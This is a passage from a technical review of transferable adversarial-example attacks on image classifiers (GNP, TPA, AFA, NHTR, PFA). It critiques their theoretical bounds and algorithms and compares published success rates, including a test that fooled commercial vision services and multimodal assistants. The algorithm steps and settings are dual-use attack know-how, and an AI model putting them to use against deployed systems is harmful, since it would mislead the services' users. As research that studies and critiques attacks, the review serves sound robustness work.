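Wu, Luo and Wunsch report that GNP's improvement was fairly constant for $\beta$ between 0.6 and 1.6, and that the step length $s$ had little effect at the values they tried. The small effect of $s$ is hard to reconcile with the derivation, in which the penalty's weight is $\lambda = \beta s$, as in PGN. A longer step at the same $\beta$ means a stronger penalty, which should change the result. The step length would have little effect if the difference between the two gradients hardly grew with the distance between the points where they are taken, which could happen if the gradient changes mostly in abrupt jumps. The finite difference would then be a poor estimate of a second derivative, and the attack's success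 would have to come from the combination of gradients itself.

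## Penalising the expected gradient norm: the theoretically provable attack (TPA)

RAP, PGN and GNP are justified by experiments and by an analogy with training. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the link between flatness and transfer still lacked theoretical analysis. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) try to provide that analysis through an upper bound on how much the loss of an adversarial example changes between the surrogate and the target. They conclude that flatness alone does not guarantee transfer, and use the bound to motivate an attack that penalises the mean gradient norm around the image.

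### The bound, term by term

Let $\delta = x^{adv} - x$ be the perturbation, $J$ the surrogate's loss and $J'$ the target's. Fan and colleagues split the target's loss into the surrogate's loss and a transfer term $D$:

$$J'(x + \delta, y) = J(x + \delta, y) + D(x + \delta, y) .$$

An adversarial example transfers well if $J$ is high and $D$ is close to zero. $D$ is usually negative, because the perturbation fits the surrogate better than the target. The theorem limits the average of $D^2$ over natural images. Leaving out the label $y$, and writing the paper's log-probabilities as losses, it is

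$$\mathbb{E}_x[D(x+\delta)^2] \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D(x)^2 + C\|\delta\|_2^2 \|\nabla D(x)\|_2^2\right]}_{\text{model difference}} + \underbrace{(1+C)\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\|\delta\|_2^2 \|\nabla J(x+\delta)\|_2^2\right]}_{\text{gradient term}} + \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|\delta\|_2^2 \sum_i |H_{ii}(x+\delta)|\Big]}_{\text{curvature term}} .$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the surrogate's loss, and $C$ is a constant that depends on how quickly the probability density of natural images changes.

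The model difference measures how much the two models' losses and gradients differ on the clean image. For a perturbation of a given length, the attacker can change this term only by choosing another surrogate. Fan and colleagues infer that a good surrogate need only make predictions close to the target's, whatever its architecture. But the term also contains $\nabla D(x)$, and two models can make similar predictions on an image while their gradients differ.

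The gradient term measures the steepness of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial example, and the curvature term measures how quickly the gradient changes there. Both depend on the direction of the perturbation, so the attacker can reduce them. The curvature term penalises both upward and downward curvature, whereas expected-loss sampling rewards upward curvature.

The bound is very loose at the usual budget. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation that changes every pixel of a standard test-bed image by the full 16/255 has a squared length of about 1,056. With $C = 1$, the gradient term alone is then 2,112 times the squared gradient norm. Even if the other terms were zero, the gradient norm would have to be below about 0.022 to guarantee a typical loss difference below 1.

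### What the proof assumes

The theorem is for small perturbations and has five numbered assumptions:

- The density $p(x)$ of natural images has an upper limit.
- The gradient of that density also has an upper limit.
- An adversarial image is no more probable in nature than the original: $p(x + \delta) \le p(x)$.
- The adversarial example has at least as high a loss on the surrogate as on the target.
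- The surrogate resembles a ResNet, with linear layers followed by rectifier units.

To justify using the bound for larger perturbations, Fan and colleagues point out that attacks proceed in small steps. However, applying the argument at every step would involve the gradients at all the intermediate images, and the theorem includes only the gradients at the two ends.

The proof begins with a first-order expansion, in which the change in $D$ is at most $\|\delta\|_2$ times the length of the difference between the two models' gradients. Squaring that difference gives

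$$\|\nabla J' - \nabla J\|_2^2 = \|\nabla J'\|_2^2 + \|\nabla J\|_2^2 - 2\, \nabla J'^\top \nabla J .$$

The attacker cannot compute $\nabla J'$, so the proof removes it using integration by parts, which turns the product of the two gradients into second derivatives of the surrogate's loss. These give the curvature term. Fan and colleagues also assume that the product is never negative, because examples made on the surrogate usually have some effect on the target. But under that assumption, the last term of the expansion can only lower the right-hand side, so dropping it would give a tighter bound than theirs, with no second derivatives. Their own algebra also gives a negative curvature contribution for a rectifier network, but they replace it with its absolute value. The upper bound remains valid, but a term that lowered it now acts as a penalty.

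The step that removes $\|\nabla J'\|_2^2$ has more serious problems. It uses a change of variables that is valid if every image receives the same perturbation, but these attacks compute a new one for each image. It also bounds the difference between two squared gradient lengths by the squared length of the gradients' difference. This bound fails for parallel gradients of lengths 3 and 2, because $9 - 4 > 1$. The constant $C$ is the largest ratio of $p(x)$ to $p(x + \delta)$, so it must be at least 1 if adversarial images are rarer than natural ones, and it could be enormous if they are extremely rare in nature. Fan and colleagues put it at 1 or less by assuming, at this step, that the density rises along the perturbation.

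The theorem's second inequality, which puts a lower limit on the target's loss, also fails. It states that $J'^2 \ge |J^2 - K|$, where $K$ is the whole right-hand side of the bound. If the surrogate's loss is 3 and the target's is 1, the smallest value that $K$ can take for that image is 4, and the inequality would require 1 to be at least 5. The bound $D^2 \le K$ does imply that $J' \ge J - \sqrt{K}$. Given these gaps, the theorem is better read as motivation for the attack than as a guarantee.

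### Why a small gradient is not enough

Fan and colleagues equate flatness with a small gradient term. An adversarial example can have a small gradient term and a large curvature term, so they conclude that flatness alone does not ensure transfer. They illustrate this with $\sin(x^2)$, where the point with the smallest slope differs from the point with the smallest sum of slope and curvature.

In this example, the slope at $x = 0$ is zero and the second derivative is 2, so the sum is 2. At the first peak, near $x = 1.25$, the slope is also zero but the second derivative is about $-6.3$. The sum is smallest near $x = 0.81$, where the second derivative is zero and the slope is 1.28. This is the steepest point on the way up to the peak, and the function's value there is only 0.61, compared with 1 at the top. Minimising the two terms with equal weight would therefore lead an attacker away from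 the maximum.

The conclusion also depends on a narrow meaning of flatness. A criterion computed over a whole neighbourhood already accounts for curvature, which is how all four criteria can distinguish the sharp peak from the flat one. Qiu and colleagues later called the conclusion erroneous, and *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), an extension of RAP, presents a bound that relates transfer to both flatness and the discrepancy between models.

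### From the bound to an objective

Computing the curvature term directly would require second derivatives, so TPA instead uses the last of the four criteria, a penalty on the mean gradient norm around the adversarial example:

$$\max_{\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left[ J(x^{adv}, y) - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\Delta} \left[ \|\nabla J(x^{adv} + \Delta, y)\|_2 \right] \right] .$$

The noise $\Delta$ changes each pixel by a uniformly random amount between $-r$ and $r$. The paper states the same problem as minimising the negated loss plus the penalty. A summary table by Qiu and colleagues instead gives TPA's objective as maximising the mean gradient norm, with no loss term. Maximising that norm would lead the attack towards steep regions.

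Small gradient norms around the image do not guarantee small second derivatives of the loss, because a small gradient can still change quickly. Fan and colleagues argue that if the norms approach zero, the gradient cannot change much between nearby points, so the second derivatives must also approach zero. This is true if the gradient is exactly zero throughout a neighbourhood. But the ripple $0.0001 \sin(1000u)$ has a slope of at most 0.1 and a second derivative that reaches 100 in size, as much as that of the sharp peak. The penalty limits curvature that persists over a distance comparable to $r$ and can miss finer ripples. This may not harm transfer, because such ripples barely change the loss.

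TPA's objective is close to what PGN maximises in practice. Fan and colleagues say that earlier attacks penalise the gradient norm only at the adversarial example. This is true of GNP, but PGN also averages over random points. The clearest difference is that TPA evaluates the loss term at the adversarial example, while PGN evaluates it at the random points. TPA therefore uses its random points only to measure the gradient norm and does not raise the mean loss around the image.

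### The algorithm

TPA avoids second derivatives with the same kind of finite difference as PGN, but steps uphill. Let $g_0$ be the gradient at the current adversarial example and $g_i$ the gradient at the $i$-th random point. Let $g_i^*$ be the gradient after a further step of length $k$ in the direction of $g_i$. The attack then follows

$$g_0 - \frac{\lambda}{kN} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i^* - g_i) .$$

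The published settings are $N = 10$, $r = 16$, $\lambda = 5$ and $k = 0.05$, with 20 steps. The paper prints no algorithm listing, but its formulas imply this procedure at each step:

1. Compute the gradient at the current adversarial example.
2. Choose ten random points within $r$ of it and compute the gradient at each.
3. From each random point, move a distance $k$ uphill and compute another gradient.
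4. Subtract the gradient at each random point from its uphill partner, and average the ten differences.
5. Multiply this average by $\lambda / k$ and subtract it from the gradient at the adversarial example.
6. Update the image with a step size of 1.6/255, keeping it within the budget.

Each step takes $1 + 2N = 21$ gradient evaluations, so 20 steps take 420 per image, close to PGN's 400. With 20 random points, each step would take 41.

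The ratio $\lambda / k$ is 100, so the attack subtracts 100 times the average difference. PGN's formula gives the corresponding difference a weight of one half. The factor of 100 also multiplies the noise in the difference, and averaging ten points removes only part of that noise.

The size of the penalty depends on the pixel scale. The paper gives its budget, radius and step size on a 0–255 scale. If $\lambda = 5$ uses that scale too, it equals about 0.02 on a 0–1 scale, six times PGN's weight. If $\lambda$ is already on the 0–1 scale, it is about 1,600 times PGN's weight.

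### Estimating a mean and a maximum

An attacker can get an unbiased estimate of the mean gradient norm in a neighbourhood from any number of random points. The largest norm among those points never exceeds the neighbourhood's true maximum and is almost always below it.

The sharp peak shows the difference. An image at its top has slopes of $100u$ at a distance $u$, so within a radius of 0.1 the mean slope is 5 and the largest is 10. Here are three invented samples of four points each:

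| Positions of the sampled points | Slopes (absolute) | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08, 0.03, 0.06, −0.01 | 8, 3, 6, 1 | 4.50 | 8 |
| 0.02, −0.09, 0.05, 0.07 | 2, 9, 5, 7 | 5.75 | 9 |
| −0.05, 0.01, 0.07, −0.06 | 5, 1, 7, 6 | 4.75 | 7 |

The sample means lie on both sides of 5, and their errors would cancel over many samples. The largest slopes are all below 10, so averaging over more samples of four would not remove the error. The expected largest slope among $N$ uniformly random points is $10N/(N+1)$, which is 8 for four points and about 9.5 for 20. For a single point it is 5, the same as the mean, which is why PGN's penalty is in effect a penalty on the mean.

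Twenty points come close to the maximum only because this example has one dimension. Take the earlier loss that curves only along the direction in which all pixels change equally. For an image in the standard test bed, the largest gradient norm among 20 random points would typically be about a four-hundredth of the true maximum. The estimate of the mean stays unbiased in any number of dimensions, and using ten points instead of one cuts its random error to about a third. But the mean is also tiny compared with the maximum in this case, so penalising it does little to reduce steepness in that direction. Estimating the mean well does not make it the best guide to transfer. The finite difference also adds a small bias, roughly proportional to $k$.

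### Results

Fan and colleagues ran their attacks on 10,000 random ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255. Their surrogates were two ResNets and two DenseNets, and their fourteen targets included two transformers, ViT and Swin. The table gives success rates in per cent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column averages the published rates over the thirteen other networks. The BSR attack cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them.

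| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 87.9 | 68.6 | 43.1 | 55.9 | 73.1 |
| Variance tuning | 89.6 | 73.5 | 54.8 | 57.9 | 80.1 |
| SSA | 95.5 | 79.6 | 54.2 | 59.6 | 83.9 |
| RAP | 95.0 | 93.8 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 89.1 |
| BSR | 97.0 | 93.6 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 92.0 |
| TPA | 99.7 | 98.7 | 93.5 | 91.0 | 97.8 |

TPA did best on every target except the surrogate, where it scored 99.85% and the other attacks in the table scored 100%. Its lead was largest on the transformers, where it averaged about 92% over the four surrogates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reached 74.6% on an adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 64.0% for BSR, and 72.8% on an Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training, compared with 56.4% for BSR. On randomised smoothing it reached 85.5%, compared with 76.1% for RAP.

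Targeted attacks succeeded much less often. TPA produced the chosen label 31.9% of the time on DenseNet-121, 14.3% on Inception v3 and 13.4% on ViT. The best competing attack, which was designed for targeted transfer, reached 22.0%, 9.6% and 9.7%.

Fan and colleagues cite the attacks most like TPA (PGN, GNP and two that average the loss, FEM and APP) but do not compare TPA with any of them in these experiments, so the results cannot show whether penalising the mean norm works better than those methods. They ran only one trial, though with 10,000 images the sampling error is at most half a percentage point.

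Some baseline figures are also puzzling. The paper states that all methods ran for 20 iterations, yet RAP's 95.0% on DenseNet-121 matches what Qin and colleagues obtained with 400. In their tests, RAP did far worse with only ten iterations, so the 95.0% may also come from a 400-iteration run.

The paper also doesn't describe removing images that the targets already misclassify. These errors matter most on robust networks, which are often less accurate on ordinary images. Plain I-FGSM succeeded 61.1% of the time on one adversarially trained network and 74.1% on another trained against perturbations ten times as large. Training against larger perturbations should make a network harder to fool, so existing errors probably account for part of the 74.1%.

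Outside the benchmark, one volunteer rated how well commercial services' outputs matched 100 perturbed images. The volunteer gave one of the two lowest scores to 79 outputs from Google Cloud Vision's classifier and 69 from its object detector. The counts were 56 for GPT-4 and 62 for Claude 3, both multimodal assistants that have since been replaced. The paper reports no scores for the unaltered images, so these counts include any mistakes the services would have made anyway.

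### What the settings change

Fan and colleagues varied TPA's four settings with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a smaller budget of 8/255, and plotted the results without giving exact figures. Success rose as the number of random points increased from 5 to 20, the most they tried, although their main experiments used 10. One would expect this, since more points give a less noisy estimate of the mean.

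Success also generally rose as the radius increased from 1 to 16 brightness levels, though it declined slightly near the top of the range on two networks. A radius of 16 is $2\varepsilon$ at this smaller budget, so TPA, like PGN and variance tuning, benefits from a neighbourhood wider than the budget.

Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 first improved transfer and then reduced it. TPA is nearly an ordinary attack when the weight is very small, but a very large weight can make it settle on a flat region of low loss, like the plateau in the two-peak example.

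TPA transferred less well with longer finite-difference steps, the opposite of what Ge and colleagues found for PGN. Unlike the PGN test, the TPA test kept $\lambda$ fixed, so the decline is better evidence that a long step makes the approximation worse. The paper tested steps from 0.01 to 0.09 but gives no reason for publishing 0.05 rather than a shorter step.

TPA reached 99.1% on DenseNet-121 with ten iterations and 99.7% with 20. Doubling the gradient evaluations from 210 to 420 therefore added less than one percentage point, though 99.1% left little room for improvement.

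### A much weaker result in a rerun

Qiu and colleagues obtained far lower success rates for TPA with ten steps and 20 random points. The table compares the two papers' results, in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Target | MI-FGSM, Fan | TPA, Fan | MI-FGSM, Qiu | TPA, Qiu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 87.9 | 99.7 | 86.1 | 90.5 |
| VGG-19 | 82.0 | 98.8 | 79.1 | 85.9 |
| Inception v3 | 68.6 | 98.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
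| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 43.2 | 72.8 | 9.4 | 9.3 |

In the rerun, TPA beat MI-FGSM on the three ordinary targets but was far behind PGN, which reached 86.3% on Inception v3. It also trailed GNP, at 69.8%, even though GNP penalises the gradient norm only at the adversarial example. This result is hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' argument that such a penalty is inadequate.

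The number of steps cannot explain the disagreement, since TPA did nearly as well with ten steps in its own paper. Different images and different versions of the target networks may explain part of it, especially on the last two targets, where the MI-FGSM figures also differ widely. On DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, however, the MI-FGSM figures are within three points of each other while the TPA figures differ by 9 and 13 points, so the implementation of TPA probably differed too. The pixel scale could be the cause, because using $\lambda = 5$ on the wrong scale would change the strength of the penalty by a factor of 255. The misprinted objective is a less likely cause, since an attack that only moved towards steep regions would probably not have beaten MI-FGSM.

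## Correcting for curvature that a small gradient can hide: AFA and NHTR

Ge and colleagues infer that an adversarial example lies in a flat region if the gradients at nearby points are small. But small gradients at the sampled points don't guarantee flatness, because the loss can drop steeply between those points and a small gradient can change quickly. Several later attacks therefore also use the drop in loss, the curvature, or the mean loss along a path to judge flatness. Their reported transfer is better than PGN's, but they also used more gradient evaluations in the same experiments.

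### Deceptive flatness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, use "deceptive flatness" for a region where the loss is flat immediately around the adversarial example but changes sharply a little farther away. They argue that RAP, which compares losses, can get stuck in a poor region if its radius or search steps are too small. PGN, which looks for small gradients, can settle in a flat patch surrounded by steep drops. They suggest that such regions result from unstable training of the surrogate or saturation of the loss function. Saturation of the cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy flattens out only where the model is confident of the correct label, and the loss there is low.

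They illustrate the problem with a drawing, but an invented one-dimensional example makes it more precise. Suppose the surrogate's loss is exactly 10 up to a distance of 0.1 from the adversarial example, falls to 2 over the next 0.01, and stays at 2 beyond that. If the target's loss is the same curve shifted by 0.3, the adversarial example has a loss of only 2 on the target, compared with 8.82 for the flat peak in the earlier example.

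At a radius of 0.1, this region passes any test of flatness, because the loss is constant and every gradient is zero. At a radius of 0.3, a zeroth-order test detects the problem because the lowest loss nearby is 2, and an exact first-order test would detect it because the largest slope is 800. But an attack that only samples gradients misses the problem unless a point lands on one of the two steep slopes, which together cover one thirtieth of the neighbourhood. Twenty random points all miss the slopes about half the time, even though the loss has fallen to 2 over 63% of the neighbourhood.

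The loss cannot drop without a nonzero gradient somewhere along the way, so the first-order criterion is sound if the radius is large enough. Deceptive flatness therefore arises from too small a radius or too few samples.

### The combined objective

Zhang and colleagues combine the largest drop in loss nearby with the largest gradient norm nearby:

$$\Psi_0 = \max_{x' \in B_r(x^{adv})} \left[ J(x^{adv}, y) - J(x', y) \right], \qquad \Psi_1 = r \max_{x' \in B_r(x^{adv})} \|\nabla J(x', y)\|_2 ,$$

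$$\max_{\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left[ J(x^{adv}, y) - \lambda \left( \beta \Psi_0 + (1 - \beta) \Psi_1 \right) \right] .$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and $\beta$ divides it between the two terms. The objective is the lowest loss nearby, as in RAP, when both equal 1, and PGN's stated objective when $\beta = 0$.

They support the combination with a bound, $\beta \Psi_0 + (1 - \beta)\Psi_1$, on how far the loss can drop between the adversarial example and a neighbouring point. But $\Psi_0$ is by definition the largest such drop, so no valid bound can be tighter than $\Psi_0$ alone. If the neighbourhood is a Euclidean ball of radius $r$, adding $\Psi_1$ loosens the bound. In their experiments, each pixel can change by $r$, so the Euclidean distance can reach $518r$ for an image in the standard test bed, and the part of the proof that uses $\Psi_1$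 fails. The bound is therefore no reason to prefer the combination to RAP's criterion.

Qiu and colleagues put more weight on the losses themselves. Across nine attacks, they found that the standard deviation of nearby losses tracked transfer more closely than the slope of the loss did.

### An update from four gradients

The adversarial flatness attack (AFA) approximates this objective without second derivatives. For each random point $x_0$ it does the following:

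1. Compute the gradient $g_0$ at $x_0$.
2. Take a short step downhill to $x_1$ and compute $g_1$.
3. Return to $x_0$, take a short step in the direction $-(g_1 - g_0)$ to $x_2$, and compute $g_2$. The gradient norm grows fastest in roughly this direction, so $x_2$ serves as the steep point.
4. Take a short step downhill from $x_2$ to $x_3$ and compute $g_3$.

The difference $g_1 - g_0$ shows how to reduce the drop in loss, and $g_3 - g_2$ shows how to reduce the gradient norm. The combined objective then gives the update

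$$g_0 + \lambda \left[ \beta (g_1 - g_0) + (1 - \beta)(g_3 - g_2) \right] .$$

Zhang and colleagues found that the average of this quantity turned negative after the seventh step, and they took this to mean that the attack had started moving in the wrong direction. If the average is over pixels, a negative value only means that the gradient points towards a darker image overall, and following it would still raise the loss. To correct the direction, they added $g_1 + g_2 + g_3$ to the update, which improved transfer considerably.

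This addition practically replaces the original objective. With the published settings of $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda \approx 0.003$, AFA adds the four gradients with almost equal weights of 0.998, 1.002, 0.998 and 1.002. PGN averages the gradient at a random point with the gradient slightly downhill from it, and AFA does this at both the random point and a steeper point nearby. AFA's penalty is as strong as PGN's, but its strength comes from the added gradients and hardly depends on $\lambda$.

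In one ablation, Zhang and colleagues report that transfer was best at intermediate values of $\beta$, and they conclude that both kinds of flatness contribute. The result is hard to explain, because changing $\beta$ from 0 to 1 at their value of $\lambda$ changes each weight by only about 0.3%, which would change the sign of the update at very few pixels.

### MonteCarlo adversarial sampling

AFA also changes where it takes its samples. After choosing a random point $x'$, it shifts the point using gradients from earlier samples in the same attack step:

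$$x_0 = x' - \gamma \, \text{sign}(\bar{g}_s), \qquad \bar{g}_s \leftarrow \eta \, \bar{g}_s - g_0 .$$

Zhang and colleagues call this MonteCarlo adversarial sampling (MCAS). They want more varied samples so that the attack does not need more of them. The running total $\bar{g}_s$ starts at zero in each attack step and is multiplied by $\eta = 0.9$ with each sample. The two minus signs cancel, so the formula moves later samples towards higher loss, whereas Qiu and colleagues' attack moves its samples towards lower loss.

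The shift $\gamma$ is only $0.15\varepsilon$, or 2.4 brightness levels, while the random noise typically changes a pixel by 28 levels. But the shift follows the gradient at every pixel, whereas the effects of the noise mostly cancel. If the gradient has the same size everywhere and the loss is nearly linear, the shift changes the loss about 45 times as much as the noise does. MCAS therefore plausibly produces more varied losses, as Zhang and colleagues found when they added it to MI-FGSM and compared it with purely random sampling and Qiu and colleagues' scheme.

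### How much AFA gains

The experiments used the ImageNet-compatible images, a budget of 16/255, ten steps, 20 random points and a radius of $3\varepsilon$. The baselines were RAP, PGN, Qiu and colleagues' earlier attack and three others, and PGN was the strongest in most cases. The table averages the published success rates, in per cent, over groups of targets. The second group contains two more convolutional networks, two transformers and two networks built from multilayer perceptrons.

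| Targets | PGN, from Inception v3 | AFA, from Inception v3 | PGN, from ResNet-50 | AFA, from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard convolutional networks | 87.0 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 92.2 |
| Six more varied networks | 66.9 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Four adversarially trained networks | 62.1 | 68.2 | 54.5 | 56.3 |

AFA led by about five or six points when the surrogate was Inception v3, but by only two to three when it was ResNet-50. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a mixer network as the target, AFA and PGN were nearly equal, at 62.3% and 62.2%. AFA also led when the surrogate was a transformer. For example, it reached 88.2% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-101, compared with 84.4% for PGN. AFA led by at least five percentage points on Baidu's commercial image-recognition service, but that test used 60 images, so a five-point lead is a difference of three images.

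The comparison with PGN did not use equal computation. AFA takes four gradients at each of 20 points over ten steps, or 800 gradient evaluations per image, while PGN takes 400. An ablation with Inception v3 as the surrogate included plain averaging with momentum. Here are the average success rates over six targets (two ResNets, two networks with ensemble adversarial training and two transformers), with PGN's rates taken from the main experiment:

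| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging with momentum | 200 | 58.5 |
| PGN | 400 | 63.3 |
| AFA without MCAS | 800 | 67.5 |
| AFA | 800 | 69.0 |

Each doubling of the computation comes with a gain of four or five points. MCAS adds 1.5 points with almost no extra computation, but repeated runs of the full attack differ by up to two points on a single target, so that gain is uncertain.

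AFA's lead may not come entirely from more computation. Its success rose quickly up to 13 random points, which take 520 evaluations, and only slowly after that, so AFA might still be ahead with roughly as many evaluations as PGN. Zhang and colleagues did not run that comparison, nor did they test PGN with 40 random points, which would match AFA's 800 evaluations.

They also tested three ways of estimating derivatives by finite differences. Transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4 was 95.2% with the published forward difference, 94.2% with a central difference and 91.0% with a backward one. A central difference, which steps both ways, is normally the most accurate of the three, so the choice of points that contribute gradients may matter more here than the accuracy of the derivative.

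### The trace and the sign of its penalty

A more direct way to avoid sharp curvature is to penalise it. Plain averaging already does this implicitly through the trace of the Hessian, with a weight that depends on the radius. Long, Tian and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization*, put the trace into the objective with a weight of its own:

$$\max_{\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \in B_r(x^{adv})} \left[ J(x', y) + \lambda \, \text{tr}\left(H(x')\right) \right] .$$

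Long and colleagues began with a minus sign, but the penalty needs a plus sign because the trace is negative at a maximum, so subtracting it would reward sharpness. In the earlier two-peak example, the trace is $-100$ at the sharp peak and $-4$ at the flat one. With $\lambda = 0.02$, subtracting the trace would give scores of 12 at the top of the sharp peak and 9.08 at the top of the flat one, so the attack would choose the sharp peak. Adding it gives 8 and 8.92, so the attack would choose the flat one. The name, negative Hessian trace regularisation (NHTR), refers to penalising the negative of the trace.

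In an appendix, Long and colleagues prove that the trace is negative near a maximum, assuming that the Hessian is continuous and that the trace at the maximum is not zero. They also measured the trace during attacks, where it stayed negative at every step and fell faster under MI-FGSM than under NHTR. But the exact trace is never negative between the creases of a rectifier network such as Inception v3, so the measured values must come from finite steps that cross creases, which makes them depend on step length.

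Away from a maximum, upward and downward curvature can cancel in the trace, a weakness NHTR shares with plain averaging. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) raises the same objection to the trace as a measure for a network's weights, and instead combines the squares of the Hessian's diagonal entries.

### Estimating curvature without the Hessian

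Hutchinson's estimator finds the trace of a matrix from products with random vectors. If the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\text{tr}(H) = \mathbb{E}_v \left[ v^\top H v \right], \qquad v^\top H v \approx \frac{J(x + hv, y) + J(x - hv, y) - 2J(x, y)}{h^2} .$$

The first equation holds because $v_i v_j$ averages to zero when $i \neq j$ and to one when $i = j$, so only the diagonal of $H$ remains. For example, suppose a $2 \times 2$ Hessian has $-100$ and $-4$ on the diagonal and 30 in the other two places. The vector $(1, 1)$ gives $-104 + 60 = -44$, and $(1, -1)$ gives $-104 - 60 = -164$. These average to $-104$, the trace. The second formula, in which $h$ is a small step size, needs only the loss at three points on a line.

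In NHTR's algorithm, however, Long and colleagues replace the random vector $v$ with the gradient direction, because earlier work found high curvature in that direction. This gives the curvature along one line, which can be very different from the trace. They still describe NHTR as penalising curvature in all directions. It uses a different direction at each of its 20 random points, but these are all gradient directions.

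Substituting the three-point formula into the objective gives a weighted average of three gradients. Let $g'$ be the gradient at the random point, $g_+$ the gradient a short step uphill, and $g_-$ the gradient a short step downhill. NHTR follows

$$\delta \, g' + \frac{1 - \delta}{2} \left( g_+ + g_- \right),$$

averaged over the random points. With the published value of $\delta = 0.3$, the weights are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35. The printed algorithms for NHTR and AFA scale the finite-difference step by the $L_1$ norm, as PGN's does, so their code probably departs from them too.

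On a quadratic peak, this update is the same as plain averaging. At a distance of 0.05 from the top of the sharp peak, $g'$ is $-5$, and the gradients 0.02 to either side, $-3$ and $-7$, also average to $-5$. PGN changes this gradient to $-6$. The curvature penalty has no effect here because the curvature is the same everywhere on the peak. NHTR can therefore move toward lower curvature only where curvature varies, and it does so by averaging the loss over a few more points near each random one.

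### How much NHTR gains

NHTR computes three gradients at each random point, so ten steps with 20 points each take 600 gradient evaluations, compared with 400 for PGN. Long and colleagues measured 813 seconds for NHTR and 689 for PGN on 100 batches of ten images, a smaller relative difference than these counts suggest.

The experiments used the ImageNet-compatible images and the usual budget. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, over five targets: ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, Inception-ResNet v2 and two transformers. The ANDA attack estimates a probability distribution over perturbations. The other baselines, including variance tuning and RAP, had lower averages.

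| Surrogate | PGN | ANDA | NHTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 64.1 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| Inception v4 | 66.5 | 66.2 | 72.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.3 | 71.4 | 78.8 |
| ViT-B | 62.9 | 63.1 | 67.8 |

NHTR led on every target, though by less in some tests against adversarially trained networks. From Inception v4 to the robust Inception-ResNet v2, for example, it reached 48.4%, compared with 47.8% for ANDA. With three surrogates together, NHTR averaged 86.3% on four adversarially trained targets, compared with 80.0% for PGN. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, it averaged 91.4% from ResNet-18 and 93.2% from ResNet-50, while PGN averaged 86.7% and 90.5%.

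Some of the baseline figures are inconsistent. RAP's success rate against one adversarially trained Inception v3 was 54.3% with one surrogate but 27.4% with three, although adding surrogates normally helps. RAP's settings may have differed between the two experiments.

NHTR also combined well with random alterations of the image, such as SSA, which alters its frequency content. On ResNet-152, attacks from Inception v3 reached 54.2% using SSA with MI-FGSM, 71.4% using NHTR alone, and 82.3% using SSA with NHTR. On the robust Inception-ResNet v2, the same three attacks reached 24.9%, 50.5% and 67.3%.

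Long and colleagues measured a trace of $-5.2$ for NHTR's adversarial examples, $-9.3$ for PGN's and $-12.5$ for RAP's. The attacks' success rates follow the same order, but three attacks with different objectives are too few to show that lower curvature causes better transfer.

In the ablations, transfer peaked at $\delta = 0.3$, a radius of $3\varepsilon$ and a finite-difference step of twice the attack's step size. It rose substantially as the number of random points increased to 20, then levelled off. The ablations tested values of $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.9, but not 1, which turns off the curvature term. A more useful control would be plain averaging over 60 independent random points, which needs the same 600 evaluations. It would show whether NHTR's extra points help because they lie along the gradient or because there are more of them.

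### Flatness along a path

Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, object that earlier methods flatten the loss at the lowest point nearby but ignore the way there. Their path flatness attack (PFA) looks along a straight line in the downhill direction. They call the end of this line a minimum, although it is only the point at a chosen distance $\rho$ and the loss may continue to fall beyond it. The attack raises the mean loss along the line:

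$$S(x') = \int_0^1 J(x' + s\,\delta_{min}, y)\, ds, \qquad \delta_{min} = -\rho \, \frac{\nabla J(x', y)}{\|\nabla J(x', y)\|} .$$

At each random point $x'$, PFA maximises $(1 - \gamma) J(x', y) + \gamma S(x')$. It estimates the integral from $n = 5$ evenly spaced points, the last at the end of the line.

The integral can differ between paths that have the same endpoints. The mean loss is 9 if the loss falls steadily from 10 to 8, but close to 8 if it drops almost at once and stays there. PFA therefore penalises an early drop more than a late one. If the target's loss is a shifted copy of the surrogate's, an early drop does more harm, because even a small shift along the path causes most of the drop.

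With $n = 1$, PFA's update has the same form as PGN's, since both mix the gradient at the random point with one gradient further downhill. With five path points and the published $\gamma = 0.1$, the gradient at the random point has a weight of 0.9 and each path gradient only 0.02. PFA therefore uses five sixths of its gradient evaluations on path gradients that together have a tenth of the total weight. On a quadratic peak, the result equals PGN's with a mixing weight of 0.06 instead of 0.5.

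The tests used 1,000 ImageNet validation images and three surrogates. Besides PGN, the baselines were TPA, variance tuning, two momentum attacks and another attack that averages gradients from nearby points. They did not include ResPA, an earlier attack that the same three authors developed with two colleagues. To make the comparison fair, Tao and colleagues gave every sampling attack five random points and a radius of $1.5\varepsilon$. These settings probably weakened PGN, which normally uses 20 points and a radius of $3\varepsilon$. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, over the eight targets other than the surrogate.

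| Surrogate | PGN | PFA |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 55.0 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.6 | 80.9 |
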